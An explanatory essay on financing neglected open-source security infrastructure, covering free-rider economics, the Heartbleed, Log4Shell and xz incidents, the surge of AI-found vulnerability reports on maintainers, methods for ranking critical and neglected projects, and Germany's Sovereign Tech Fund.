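# Financing neglected safety-critical public goods under strain from AI: lessons from open-source funding

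## Why shared safety infrastructure goes unpaid, and what AI has changed

A public good, such as street lighting, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay. A safety public good is one whose failure exposes many people to serious harm. Examples include a flood barrier, a shared catalogue of known software flaws and the code that encrypts a bank transfer. People can use these goods without paying for them, so the goods tend to receive less money than their users as a group would find worth spending.

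Open-source software is software whose code anyone may inspect, use, change and redistribute, and much of it is a safety public good. According to figures cited in *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026), over 96% of codebases contain open-source software, and it makes up 70 to 90% of a typical software stack. Companies build their products on dependencies, which are pieces of software that other software needs in order to work. Each dependency has maintainers, who review changes, fix faults and issue releases. Some do this as their job, but many do it in the evening after a different job. In the past two years, AI tools have made it far easier to find flaws in their code, and the same few people have had to deal with the findings.

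### The repair that nobody buys

Suppose a widely used software library needs a repair that costs €200,000. The repair is worth €500 to each of the thousand firms that use the library, or €500,000 in total, so it should go ahead. But a firm that paid for it alone would spend €200,000 to gain €500.

If all 1,000 firms split the bill, each would pay €200 and come out €300 ahead. But each firm does better by not paying, whatever the others do. If the other 999 pay, their share rises to about €200.20, and the firm that stayed out gets the repaired library and keeps its €200. If the others don't pay, its €200 would buy nothing. Benefiting from a shared resource without contributing to its cost is called free riding, and it requires no bad faith. Even a coalition of 400 willing firms could only just cover the bill, at €500 each. They would break even, while the 600 firms outside collected the whole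 €300,000 surplus.

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good a society should provide. With an ordinary good, each buyer stops when one more unit is worth no more to them than its price. With a public good, every user enjoys the same unit at once, so the benefits add up. The right amount is the point where the users' summed marginal benefits equal the marginal cost:

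MB₁(G) + MB₂(G) + … + MBₙ(G) = MC(G)

Here G is the amount of the good, n is the number of users, MBᵢ(G) is what one more unit is worth to user i, and MC(G) is what that unit costs. A firm acting for itself considers only its own term on the left, so for the repair it weighs €500 against €200,000. The Samuelson condition also implies when spending should stop. If a more cosmetic repair to the same library also cost €200,000 but was worth only €150 to each firm, the sum would be €150,000, and a sensible funder would not pay for it.

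Real users differ in size. Mancur Olson pointed out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a user large enough to gain more than the whole cost may simply pay it, letting everyone else benefit for free. That is part of why companies employ many engineers to work on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. But large users don't always pay. Apple has shipped curl, a tool and library for transferring data over networks, with every version of its desktop system since September 2001. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, writes that Apple has never sponsored the project or been a customer. A large user can also wait if it expects the work to get done anyway.

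Stenberg's project, curl, came close to testing this in July 2026. For the whole month, its maintainers refused to take reports of security flaws, but promised paying support customers that nothing would change for them. A seller can withhold support from companies that don't pay, so worried companies had a private reason to sign a support contract. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that none did, and Stenberg concludes that commercial users were not worried. They may equally have assumed that the maintainers would start taking reports again in August, as they did. One month at one project is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

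These problems affect upkeep more than new features, because usually somebody wants a particular feature enough to fund it. A company that needs curl to support a new protocol can hire a developer, agree a date and ship the result in its own product, so it gets much of the benefit. If it funds a week's work fixing a vulnerability that no attacker has used yet, it has nothing to announce, and the attack that didn't happen doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. The company also pays for a feature only once, but someone has to maintain it for as long as people use it. Money for features, though welcome, can therefore leave a project with more unpaid work than before.

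A visible disaster does bring in money. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) admits to being jealous of projects that once "shipped a horrible bug", because some of them then got the money to hire several full-time engineers. Advocates also make the public case for funding when disasters happen. Quintin (2026) made it for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, in the week that flaws in the web language PHP took many sites offline. Between disasters, volunteers don't always ask for money either, and Domenech Burin notes that their culture has historically discouraged talk of pay.

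### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

Heartbleed became public in April 2014. OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, failed to check a length field, and an attacker could therefore read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory per request, sometimes including passwords or private keys. A contributor had submitted the code at the end of 2011, one OpenSSL developer had reviewed it, and the mistake stayed in released versions for two years. Steve Marquess, who handled the money for the project's foundation, wrote within days that OpenSSL typically got about $2,000 a year in donations. It had one person working on it full time. Marquess thought it needed at least six. (Large companies put together a pooled fund within weeks.)

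Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, followed in December 2021. Log4j is a library that Java programs use to record events, and one of its features looked up addresses that appeared in the recorded text. An attacker who could get a server to log a crafted line, such as a username or chat message, could make the server fetch and run hostile code. A user had contributed the feature in 2013, and the maintainers had kept it to avoid breaking older programs, although by one maintainer's account they disliked it. When the flaw became public, Ralph Goers, one of the main developers, had a full-time job elsewhere and three sponsors on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Log4j belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, which is well known but relies on volunteer labour and sponsorships. Apache's income in 2024 was $2,379,402, against $292,217,236 for the Linux Foundation, the largest open-source umbrella body,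 according to Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*.

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was investigating why remote logins took half a second longer than they should when he found a backdoor (a hidden way in) in xz Utils, a compression package that most Linux systems include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had deliberately put it there after spending more than two years submitting useful changes and earning the right to issue releases. Lasse Collin, the only maintainer before Jia Tan, had written in 2022 that xz was an unpaid hobby and that mental health problems limited what he could do. At the time, unfamiliar accounts were pressing him to let somebody else help. Neglect, the gap between the upkeep a resource needs and the upkeep it receives, gave the attacker an opening. Collin might have found the offer of help easier to decline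 if he had had a paid colleague, though nobody can show that he would have.

These three cases are a skewed sample because people remember them for going wrong. Many one-person projects never have a disaster, and companies with thousands of engineers ship dangerous flaws every month. The cases do show that very widely used code could depend on one or a few people, and that most of its users didn't know.

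### What the trillion-dollar estimates measure

Advocates of funding often begin with how much open source is worth. The best-known estimates come from a 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. *The Value of Open Source Software* estimates that rewriting the most widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion, and that the cost would be $8.8 trillion if every company had to write its own copy of everything it uses. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* reports that the packages' value to users ranges from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion under different assumptions.

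*Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (Whitacre, 2024) explains how the two figures were calculated. The $4.15 billion comes from a standard engineering model that converts the size of each package into labour costs. The $8.8 trillion comes from multiplying each package's cost by the estimated number of companies using it, so it includes the cost of the same code roughly 2,100 times. Whitacre objects that companies which lost their free software would mostly buy a replacement from a vendor instead of each building one. An appendix to *The Value of Open Source Software* estimates the cost in that scenario, which Whitacre reads as $177 million. He seems right about what companies would do, since a carmaker that lost curl would look for a supplier long before it wrote its own transfer library.

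For a grantmaker, however, the total is almost irrelevant. The Samuelson condition concerns the value of the next unit of upkeep, while these estimates cover the value of the whole project. If one project is worth €1 billion to its users and has twenty paid engineers, and another is worth €50 million and has one tired volunteer, the next €200,000 probably does more good at the smaller project, but a ranking by total value would send it to the larger one. The replacement-cost method also leaves out maintenance because it counts lines of code, as *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) points out. A maintainer who removes a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit) by deleting 300 lines makes the software safer but lowers its estimated value.

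### From false reports to real ones

A project can also become more neglected without losing any funding, if the work it needs increases. AI has increased the work needed for open-source security, at first mainly by wasting people's time.

curl used to pay a bug bounty, a cash reward for outsiders who report vulnerabilities. When finding a flaw took an expert days, the reward bought expert days. Once a language model could produce a convincing report in minutes, the same reward attracted guesses. In slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg takes one such submission apart: the faulty function did not exist, the debugging session was invented and the crash never happened. A maintainer still had to read it carefully enough to know that. curl ended the paid programme in January 2026 because of the flood, as Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying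 to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, recounts. The project also moved its reporting to GitHub, regretted it, and from 1 March was back on HackerOne, the platform it had left, still with no reward money, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*.

The reports then improved, and by April Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, no longer counted junk as a problem. curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, which was more than double that of earlier years. Of these reports, 15 to 16% were real vulnerabilities, a share as high as or higher than before AI, and many of the rest described ordinary bugs. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and git, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. On one Thursday in May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, about as many as it had received in two months two years earlier,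 according to Stenberg's mailing-list letter *Daniel's week* (May 2026). By the end of that month, the average was more than one a day. At one report a day, with 15% confirmed, curl would have about 55 vulnerabilities a year, close to the 50 Stenberg had forecast in April.

Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, dates the change to spring 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model and OpenAI opened comparable programmes. The change began slightly earlier for the most closely watched code. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) describes how AI found all twelve flaws fixed in OpenSSL's January release. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, found and validated more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source projects in a first round of research,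 according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS cited the figure when it and four other companies gave $12.5 million to help.

OpenSSL's team told Poireault in August that its security inbox had gone from around nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Robinson estimates in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a report can take a maintainer two to eight unbudgeted hours. At that rate, nine messages a month take up at most half of one full-time job, and 70 take up between one job and nearly four. The top of that range is probably too high, since some of the messages are only enquiries, but even the bottom is a full-time workload that the team didn't have a year earlier.

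The Linux kernel's private security list went through both phases. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer quoted in Willison (2026), said the list received two or three reports a week around 2024, then about ten a week, with AI slop accounting for the whole increase, and then five to ten a day from the start of 2026. Most of the recent reports were correct, and the team brought in more maintainers to handle them. On 17 May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of duplicate reports. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* explains that researchers were running the same tools on the same code and separately filing the same bugs, on a list where they couldn't see each other's reports. Maintainers spent their time pointing people to fixes made weeks earlier.

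According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), most bugs sent to the security team are regular bugs mislabelled as security bugs. This is compatible with Tarreau's account, because a report can correctly identify a bug but misjudge its danger. Stenberg likewise finds at curl that the tools are very good at spotting faults but still weak at judging whether a fault matters for security.

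Some projects still receive junk submissions, so curl's experience may be better than average. A Linux Foundation survey found that poor AI submissions hit large projects hardest, and that those projects' maintainers now name burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

### More findings, less time, cheaper repair

AI affects this problem in three ways, one of which makes it smaller, and each calls for a different kind of funding.

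If AI finds ten flaws of the same size in a year, where people used to find one, the repairs cost €2 million and are worth €5 million to the thousand firms in the earlier example. Each firm would gain €5,000 from repairs that cost €2 million, so it still does nothing. The loss from free riding rises from €300,000 to €3 million, though no firm has changed its behaviour.

That overstates things somewhat, because newly found flaws tend to be less serious. Between October 2023 and October 2026 curl published no vulnerability that it rated high, and some of the new findings will look more like the €150 repair than the €500 one. But nobody knows which until someone has done the triage, which means checking incoming reports, discarding false or duplicate ones and ranking the rest. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line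 business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Half an hour of an engineer's time on each came to $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan, before any fixes. A vendor has reason to choose a striking case, but maintainers describe a similar imbalance. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (GitHub, 2026) describes a November pilot in which the company reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Someone has to pay for that triage, and several new industry coalitions now offer to.

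**Less time between disclosure and attack.** Security researchers normally tell maintainers about a flaw privately so that it can be fixed before it becomes public. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, depends on outsiders not discovering the flaw in the meantime. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn small public clues into working attacks, so secrecy protects users for a shorter time. Torvalds treats any flaw found by AI as already public, reasoning that somebody else has probably found it too. Under the kernel's rules, such reports now go openly and directly to the relevant maintainers. curl still handles at least its worst flaws in secret. When a serious one was reported in the autumn, the project withheld the details and brought its next release forward by a few weeks, to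 14 October.

The evidence for the shorter interval is thinner than for the number of reports. It is mostly an inference from what the tools can do, though the duplicate reports support it, since an attacker can run the same tools as five honest researchers. Suppliers are already acting on it. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, has moved to a two-week update cycle, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Even a prompt fix can take a long time to reach users, because an application made of many components needs each of them patched and re-released in sequence. In 2026 a large American power company asked Stenberg to update an old copy of curl's library that it had found on its Windows machines. He couldn't, because another application had installed the file and only that application's developer could safely replace it.

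**Cheaper repair.** AI also writes fixes, and some of them are good. Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, some to codebases of up to 4.5 million lines. AISLE, a company that finds flaws with AI, says it found 20 OpenSSL vulnerabilities in six months and that the project accepted its fixes for ten of them. OpenSSL's maintainers also run AISLE's system on proposed changes, which stops some flaws before they reach a release. In the example, if AI cut the cost of the repair from €200,000 to €20,000, the number of firms needed to cover it would drop from 400 to 40, few enough to meet in person.

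How much work AI saves maintainers depends on which part of the job took the most time. At curl, Stenberg says, assessing a report takes from hours to days, while fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick. Reports rarely include a fix. A machine-written patch therefore saves only the quick part of the job, unless the sender has also shown that the flaw is real and that the patch breaks nothing else. Torvalds was asking for this when he told researchers to read the documentation and "create a patch too".

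It is unclear how long the surge will last. A HAProxy developer, commenting under Stenberg's April post, thought the reports were clearing a backlog of bugs, some more than ten years old, and would become less frequent once it was gone. Stenberg also expects the surge to slow eventually, but notes that the tools are still improving and that every new feature brings new flaws. At curl it hadn't slowed by October. That month's release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, up from nine in the previous one, although some of those reports may have been waiting for the July pause to end. A project like OpenSSL needs extra staff for a year or two if the surge is mostly a backlog, but if new flaws keep turning up at this rate, it needs permanent posts, which are much harder to fund.

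## Finding projects that are both critical and neglected

A funder first has to find the few projects that are both critical and neglected. The Python Package Index (PyPI), from which Python programmers download shared code, held more than 700,000 packages in February 2026, and most of them could probably disappear without anyone but their authors noticing. A project's criticality is how much harm would follow if it failed or an attacker compromised it.

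Projects that are both critical and neglected are hard to find because many of the easiest signs that a project matters, such as a large number of contributors and frequent releases, are also signs that somebody is already maintaining it.

### Nominations and applications

The simplest method is to ask experts. The Core Infrastructure Initiative, the pooled fund that large companies set up after Heartbleed, began with OpenSSL and soon moved on to OpenSSH, NTP and GnuPG, according to Threatpost's *Census Project Identifies Open Source Tools at Risk*. Most security engineers could have named these programs, which handle remote logins, clock synchronisation and email encryption. But experts nominate software they already know and worry about. A panel asked in 2020 for critical security software would probably have listed a dozen encryption libraries before a tool for writing log files.

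By 2015 the initiative wanted a more systematic way to find projects. Emily Ratliff, then a senior director at the Linux Foundation, told eWEEK that an automated risk score should speed up its decisions on grant proposals. The initiative planned to consider the data alongside the proposals.

With open applications, the funder publishes a criterion and projects apply. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, for example, looks for components that are vital to developing other software or that enable digital networking, as Domenech Burin describes. Applications provide information that no dataset has, chiefly what the maintainers would do with the money and whether they want it. But the most overworked maintainers have the least time to write an application.

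A voluntary badge scheme suggests how many projects a form can miss. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) lets maintainers earn a badge by assessing their own project against a list of good practices. In *Apples and apples?*, Plate (2022) checked 1,413 widely used packages and found that 47 projects took part and 12 of those had earned the basic badge. Many of the assessments were out of date. A grant is a much stronger incentive than a badge, so a funder should expect more replies, but the projects that don't reply will still include some that it most wants to reach.

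### Censuses of widely used software

A census can assess projects that haven't applied for funding. The Core Infrastructure Initiative and the US Department of Homeland Security paid for the first one, according to the Linux Foundation, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research body, carried it out. In *Census I Whitepaper*, Wheeler and Khakimov (2015) assessed a set of packages from Debian, a widely used version of Linux, on metrics that included contributor activity, popularity, published vulnerabilities and exposure to the network. They then listed the "riskiest" packages. Packages with few contributors were considered riskier, so the ranking took neglect into account.

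A single combined risk score, however, can give an abandoned package that few people use the same score as a heavily used package that is slightly short of help, and a funder can't tell the two apart from the score alone. The census also covered only software packaged by Debian, and it took its activity data from a public directory called Open Hub, so any data missing from the directory was also missing from the census.

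Census II, by Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science and the Linux Foundation, addressed the narrower question of which open-source libraries organisations build into their applications. The data came from companies that sell tools for listing the open-source components in private code. Several of these vendors shared what their customers' scans had found in 2020. The main advantage of Census II is that it covers private software, such as banks' internal payment systems, which doesn't appear in public dependency graphs.

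The Linux Foundation's *Census II of Free and Open Source Software* ranks packages by how often they were used, in eight separate lists. It separates npm, the JavaScript registry, from everything else because JavaScript programs use so many tiny packages that they would fill any combined list. It also separates the packages developers chose directly from those brought in by other packages. The most used JavaScript package was lodash when only direct use counted, but debug when indirect use was included. Outside JavaScript, including indirect use changed the top package from slf4j-api, a Java logging interface, to Amazon's toolkit for the Go language.

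Census II measured only use, so a library with forty paid engineers could rank next to one with a single volunteer. It covered application libraries, which leaves out much of the operating-system software underneath, and the vendors' customers were not a random sample of users. The counts also don't reflect where the software runs, so a library in a thousand marketing websites ranks above one in fifty hospitals. Because the lists rank packages, one project can appear several times. Plate traced 264 Java packages on the lists to 169 projects.

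### The Criticality Score

A census takes years and needs private data. The Securing Critical Projects WG's *criticality score*, maintained by a working group (WG) of the OpenSSF, needs only public data, and anyone can run it on a project in a few minutes. It gives each project a number between 0 and 1, using a formula by Rob Pike, one of the designers of the Go language:

C = (1 / Σαᵢ) × Σ αᵢ · log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))

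Sᵢ is the project's value on signal i, such as its number of contributors. Tᵢ is a threshold beyond which more of that signal adds nothing, and αᵢ is the signal's weight. The logarithmic fraction turns each signal into a number from 0 to 1, and the rest of the formula takes a weighted average. Because of the logarithms, going from 10 contributors to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

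Suppose the score used only two signals, dependents and contributors, with the equal weights and the thresholds of 500,000 and 5,000 that they have in the real score. For a project with 50,000 dependents and three contributors, the dependents contribute log(50,001)/log(500,001), or about 0.82, and the contributors contribute log(4)/log(5,001), or about 0.16. The average is 0.49. If the same project had 300 contributors, the contributor figure would be 0.67 and the score would rise to 0.75. The project would rank much higher, even though its failure would expose just as many people and would be far less likely.

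The full score has ten signals, and the others mostly make this worse. Besides contributors and dependents, they are the project's age, the number of organisations its contributors come from, commits (recorded code changes), releases, issues closed, issues updated, comments per issue, and the time since the last update. Around two thirds of the positive weight goes to signals of staffing and activity. The time since the last update has a negative weight, on the reasoning that people are less likely to rely on unmaintained projects. A ten-year-old project with 50,000 dependents, three contributors from one organisation, and no commits, releases or discussion for a year scores about 0.32. Ten times as many dependents would raise its score only to 0.36. A funder working down the list from the top would reach this project very late, if at all.

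That becomes a mistake only when someone uses the ranking as a list of which projects need help, since the formula's makers describe it as a measure of a project's influence and importance.

Even as a measure of importance, the score has gaps. Its "dependents" figure counts how often other projects mention a given project in their commit messages, a rough method that also works for languages such as C that have no central package registry. It misses private software, and the published lists include only projects on GitHub. A separate project also called *Criticality Score* (2024) tries to extend coverage beyond GitHub with dependency data from several Linux distributions and other code-hosting sites.

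Anyone using the score should also check the arithmetic. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index*, which uses it to choose projects from outside the foundation and then prunes the list by hand, prints a sample calculation that divides by 9.5. The weights, including the negative one, add up to 8.5. The sample project should get 0.94, not 0.84. (The tool itself divides by 8.5, judging by its published result for Kubernetes, which is 0.991.)

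Plate tested whether the score and Census II identify the same projects as critical. He calculated scores for 1,342 of the census packages, compared them with the score's top 200 projects in each language, and found little overlap. The census packages averaged only 0.45, and one scored 0.02. Plate suggests several reasons, including that the census favours older projects and the score doesn't account for private use. Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project that pays for security work, used both lists as a starting point, which seems sensible when the lists differ so much and neither is clearly right.

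### Underproduction

In *Underproduction*, Champion and Hill (2021) measured neglect in 21,902 Debian packages by how far each package's maintenance was from what its importance called for. If volunteers spread their effort in proportion to need, the most important package would also be the best maintained, the second most important would be the second best maintained, and so on. This doesn't happen because volunteers choose their own tasks.

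For importance they used the number of computers with the package installed, from 201,484 machines whose owners had agreed to report this to Debian. For quality they used how quickly people resolved bugs, drawing on the full history of 461,656 bug reports and allowing for how severe each bug was. They preferred speed to a simple count of bugs because a count partly reflects how many people are looking. They then ranked every package on both measures, with 1 as the lowest rank, and calculated

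U = log(importance rank / quality rank)

A package with the same rank for importance and quality gets 0. One that ranks 20,000th for importance and 2,000th for quality gets the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, and is underproduced. A negative value means that the package gets more care than its popularity would suggest.

Most packages (14,604) had ten or fewer bugs, too few for a confident judgement. The statistical model therefore pulls the estimate for a package with little history towards the Debian average and produces a range for U instead of a single value. Champion and Hill called a package underproduced only if its whole 95% range was above zero. At least 4,327 packages, or about one in five, met this standard.

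One check on the measure was how often someone other than the official maintainer had updated a package, which Debian developers treat as a sign of trouble. The model predicted about 0.05 such updates for a typical package with U = 0 and 0.50 for one with U = 5, a score close to the worst in the distribution. This supports the measure less strongly than it seems to, because a popular package with slow repairs attracts outside help almost by definition.

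Desktop software ranked higher on the list than a security funder would expect. The most underproduced package was GNOME Power Manager, which handles battery and screen settings. Of the 30 most underproduced packages, 12 belonged to desktop windowing systems and another seven also served desktop users. Some had very serious bugs, and other software relied on many of them, so the ranking did identify real problems. But installation counts don't distinguish a bug that stops a screen from dimming from one that leaks an encryption key.

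Because the formula uses a ratio, a package ranked 200th from the bottom for importance and 20th from the bottom for quality gets the same 2.3 as the much more popular package above. A funder who sorted by U alone would send money to software that hardly anyone uses. The measure is also relative, so half the packages in Debian could look fine even if all of them were badly neglected.

The most practical problem with this measure is that it can reflect the work of Debian's packagers rather than that of the project that writes the software. Champion and Hill counted a bug as closed once Debian's packager had forwarded it to the project. A healthy project can therefore score as slow because Debian is short of packagers, while a project whose volunteer maintainer is overwhelmed with bugs can score as fast because Debian forwards them quickly.

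### How maintenance spreads through Python

The newest method tries to estimate what a funder would gain by improving each package. Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, built it from a snapshot of 718,750 PyPI packages and just over two million dependencies between them. For a package p, the calculation is

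E(p) = Δm(p) × n(p)

Here n(p) is the number of packages that depend on p, directly or indirectly, including p itself. Δm(p) is the change in p's maintenance score, which an automated OpenSSF check sets from 0 to 10 based on commits and issue activity over the past 90 days.

The model uses two scenarios, one that raises every package's score to 10 and one that drops it to 0. Suppose 10,000 packages rely on a library that scores 2. Improving it to 10 would add 8 × 10,000, or 80,000 points, while losing what little maintenance it has would subtract 20,000. If the library already scored 10, improvement would add nothing, and losing its maintenance would subtract 100,000 points. The first scenario therefore ranks packages by importance and neglect together, while the second identifies well-maintained packages that many others rely on. Dividing by the total for all packages turns each result into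 a share.

Tsakpinis and colleagues worked down both rankings until they had at least 80% of the total in each, then merged the two selections. The merged set contained only 730 packages, or 0.1% of PyPI. They compared it with the packages that three existing support schemes reach, and with a selection by PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages by their links.

| Selection | Packages | Share of possible improvement | Share of possible loss | Packages with a donation link |
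|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact model | 730 | 80.0% | 82.2% | 33.6% |
| PageRank | 730 | 69.7% | 84.6% | not reported |
| Tidelift (fully supported) | 277 | 22.7% | 38.7% | 76.9% |
| Ecosyste.ms | 97 | 25.9% | 38.0% | 58.8% |
| GitHub Sponsors | 20,433 | 27.9% | 36.7% | almost all |

Tidelift pays maintainers out of companies' subscriptions, Ecosyste.ms runs funds for widely reused projects, and GitHub Sponsors lets anyone donate to a developer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because the 730 packages were bound to do well on the measure used to select them, and 97 packages can't be expected to cover as much as 730. Ecosyste.ms does fairly well for its size. The GitHub Sponsors result is harder to explain this way, because donors reached more than 20,000 packages but covered little over a quarter of the possible improvement. People tend to sponsor developers they have heard of,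 and few users know who maintains a dependency four levels down.

PageRank is slightly better than the impact model at finding packages whose collapse would do damage. It is worse at finding packages that money could improve, because it includes no information about maintenance. The two methods agreed on 425 of the 730 packages.

The reliability of the 730 depends mainly on the maintenance score, which is based on recent activity, a poor measure of adequate upkeep. A small library that its author finished years ago and needs no changes gets a low score and looks neglected. A project like curl, with constant commits and a security team that had to shut its inbox for a month, would score at or near 10, and the model would show almost no room for improvement. AI-generated reports increase issue activity, so a project flooded with them can look healthier than it did before.

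The model also gives every dependent package equal weight, whether it is a student's exercise or part of a payment system, and it covers only packages on PyPI. Python itself uses OpenSSL for encrypted connections, but packages don't have to declare that, so the model doesn't capture OpenSSL's importance to Python programs. Tsakpinis and colleagues say they move scores to 0 or 10 to compare selections, not to forecast what a grant would do.

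### Did any list give a warning?

None of these lists existed when the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL became public in April 2014, but the information needed to flag the project did. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) describes OpenSSL as "almost moribund" at the time, even though public web servers and more than a billion mobile devices relied on it. A funder who compared its use with its staffing would have ranked it near the top, but one who ranked projects by reported bugs might have passed over it, because Walden found fewer reports before Heartbleed than after, when people started looking for bugs.

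Census II, a study of open-source use, did not list log4j until after Log4Shell. Its preliminary list of the 20 most used components, published in February 2020 and covered by Tech Monitor, included two Java logging libraries, slf4j and logback, but not log4j. The full census came out in March 2022, three months after Log4Shell, and ranked log4j 38th among directly used packages outside JavaScript. Because its scans dated from 2020, faster publication could have shown that log4j was widely used, but not that its maintainers were doing the work around full-time jobs.

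Log4j's 38th place may not reflect the use of the vulnerable code, because the name "log4j" covers several packages and Log4Shell affected only log4j-core. An older generation of the library, which Log4Shell did not affect, is called simply "log4j". Google (2021) first estimated that the flaw affected more than 35,000 Java packages, then cut the figure to just over 17,000 after removing those that used only a companion package, log4j-api.

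Wheeler and Khakimov warned about xz-utils in June 2015, when their first census listed it among the "riskiest" packages, almost nine years before Andres Freund found the backdoor. They were looking for software likely to contain accidental flaws, not for projects that a patient attacker could take over, but a shortage of maintainers makes both problems more likely.

The 2015 census that flagged xz also listed many packages that never had a crisis, and nobody could have said then which one would. One hit in three cases is weak evidence that such lists predict disasters. The census's failure to get xz a paid maintainer is more instructive. The fund that had commissioned the census was using it to choose projects, yet in 2022, seven years after the warning, Lasse Collin was still describing xz as an unpaid hobby.

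### An order of work for a funder

*Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII) Open Source Software Census II Strategy* (Wheeler and Dossett, 2017) proposes first finding the most important projects and then finding which of those most need investment. Separating the two steps avoids a flaw in the Criticality Score, in which a shortage of contributors cancels out a large number of users. Importance should also come first because thousands of packages have no active maintainer, and most of them aren't important enough for that to matter.

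To judge importance, a funder should combine lists instead of looking for the best one. Scan data covers private applications, dependency graphs cover open-source code, and Linux distributions cover system software that both can miss. Since Plate found so little overlap, a project that ranks high on any one list should be shortlisted. Someone then has to check by hand what would break if each shortlisted project failed, because the counts don't show whether the software is used by a hospital or a marketing site.

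Measuring neglect requires more recent data than measuring importance. A library that was essential in 2024 is probably still essential, but the work it needs can multiply within a year, as it did at OpenSSL. The useful figures are how many people can review and release code, how many of their hours are paid, how many security reports arrive and how long the serious ones stay open. Funders can roughly estimate some of these from public activity data. They could reasonably reassess importance once a year and neglect every few months.

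The third step is to find out whether the project can accept and use money. Among the 730 Python packages, 96.6% listed a way to contact somebody but only 33.6% had a donation link. For about two thirds of them, the funder would have to arrange a contract, or find an organisation to hold the money, before it could pay anyone. That takes staff time, but a fund that skips these projects will end up favouring those that already know how to raise money. Maintainers may also have no time for more paid work. Domenech Burin's evaluation of German grants found more code changes at the funded projects but no significant increase in the number of contributors, so a project whose only maintainer already has a full-time job may need the funder to help recruit someone. Sometimes the money is better spent moving users to an alternative. The Core Infrastructure Initiative used its census to look for software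 that people could retire as well as software to support.

The funder should wait until then to contact the maintainers, because each conversation takes time from the people it is trying to help. Of the 730 packages, 311 appeared to have a single maintainer, based on who owned the code repository. Two or three people could get through that many calls in a few months. The maintainers can say whether a quiet project is finished or abandoned, whether a replacement is already on the way, and which job they keep putting off. They can also correct any errors in the data, such as counting every member of a large organisation as a maintainer or missing the one person who does the work.

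The funder should also check who a project's maintainers are. By 2023 an analyst could have identified xz as critical and short of help, and offered a grant to its most active maintainer, Jia Tan, who planted a backdoor in it the following year.

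## Government programmes that pay for open-source upkeep

After choosing a neglected project, a government must pay people who may have no company, charity or shared bank account, and show taxpayers what the money bought. Germany set up an agency to do this. The European Union has relied mainly on small grants and rewards for finding flaws.

Lührsen, Heimstädt and Gegenhuber (2025), in *Organizing Public Support for Open Digital Infrastructure*, trace the campaign for the German agency to late 2020, when people from civil society, politics and the technology community saw a gap in public funding. Germany's Prototype Fund paid for new open-source ideas and the US-based Open Technology Fund backed tools for free speech, but neither paid to maintain the underlying software. Some of the campaigners had worked at these funds. The German parliament provided about €2.55 million in May 2022, and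 the Sovereign Tech Fund started that September inside SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which gave it administrative support.

The fund's budget reached €19.5 million in 2024, about a tenth of the €198 million that Germany allocated to Microsoft licences. That November the fund became one programme of a new Sovereign Tech Agency, which had around ten full-time staff by the end of the year.

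### From application to contract

Maintainers apply to the fund through an online form. According to the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Sovereign Tech Fund* guidance, the work must cost more than €50,000, the code must have an open licence, and no other public body can already be paying for the same tasks. The fund doesn't pay for prototypes or, at present, for user-facing applications such as messaging apps. Its staff don't advise applicants beforehand on whether a project fits.

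Staff judge eligible proposals on six criteria. Prevalence is how widely other software uses the technology, and relevance is its importance to sectors such as health care or energy. Vulnerability, the fund's term for neglect, means that important work lacks money or can't get done for some other structural reason. The other three criteria are the benefit to the public, the quality of the plan and the applicants' expertise.

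Assessing importance and neglect separately avoids the main flaw of the Criticality Score. But the published criteria have no weights, so an outsider can't tell whether a very widely used project with some funding would rank above a less used one with none. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (2024), a qualitative study of projects chosen by the agency and by an OpenSSF fund, concludes that neither security nor sustainability alone fully explains the choices.

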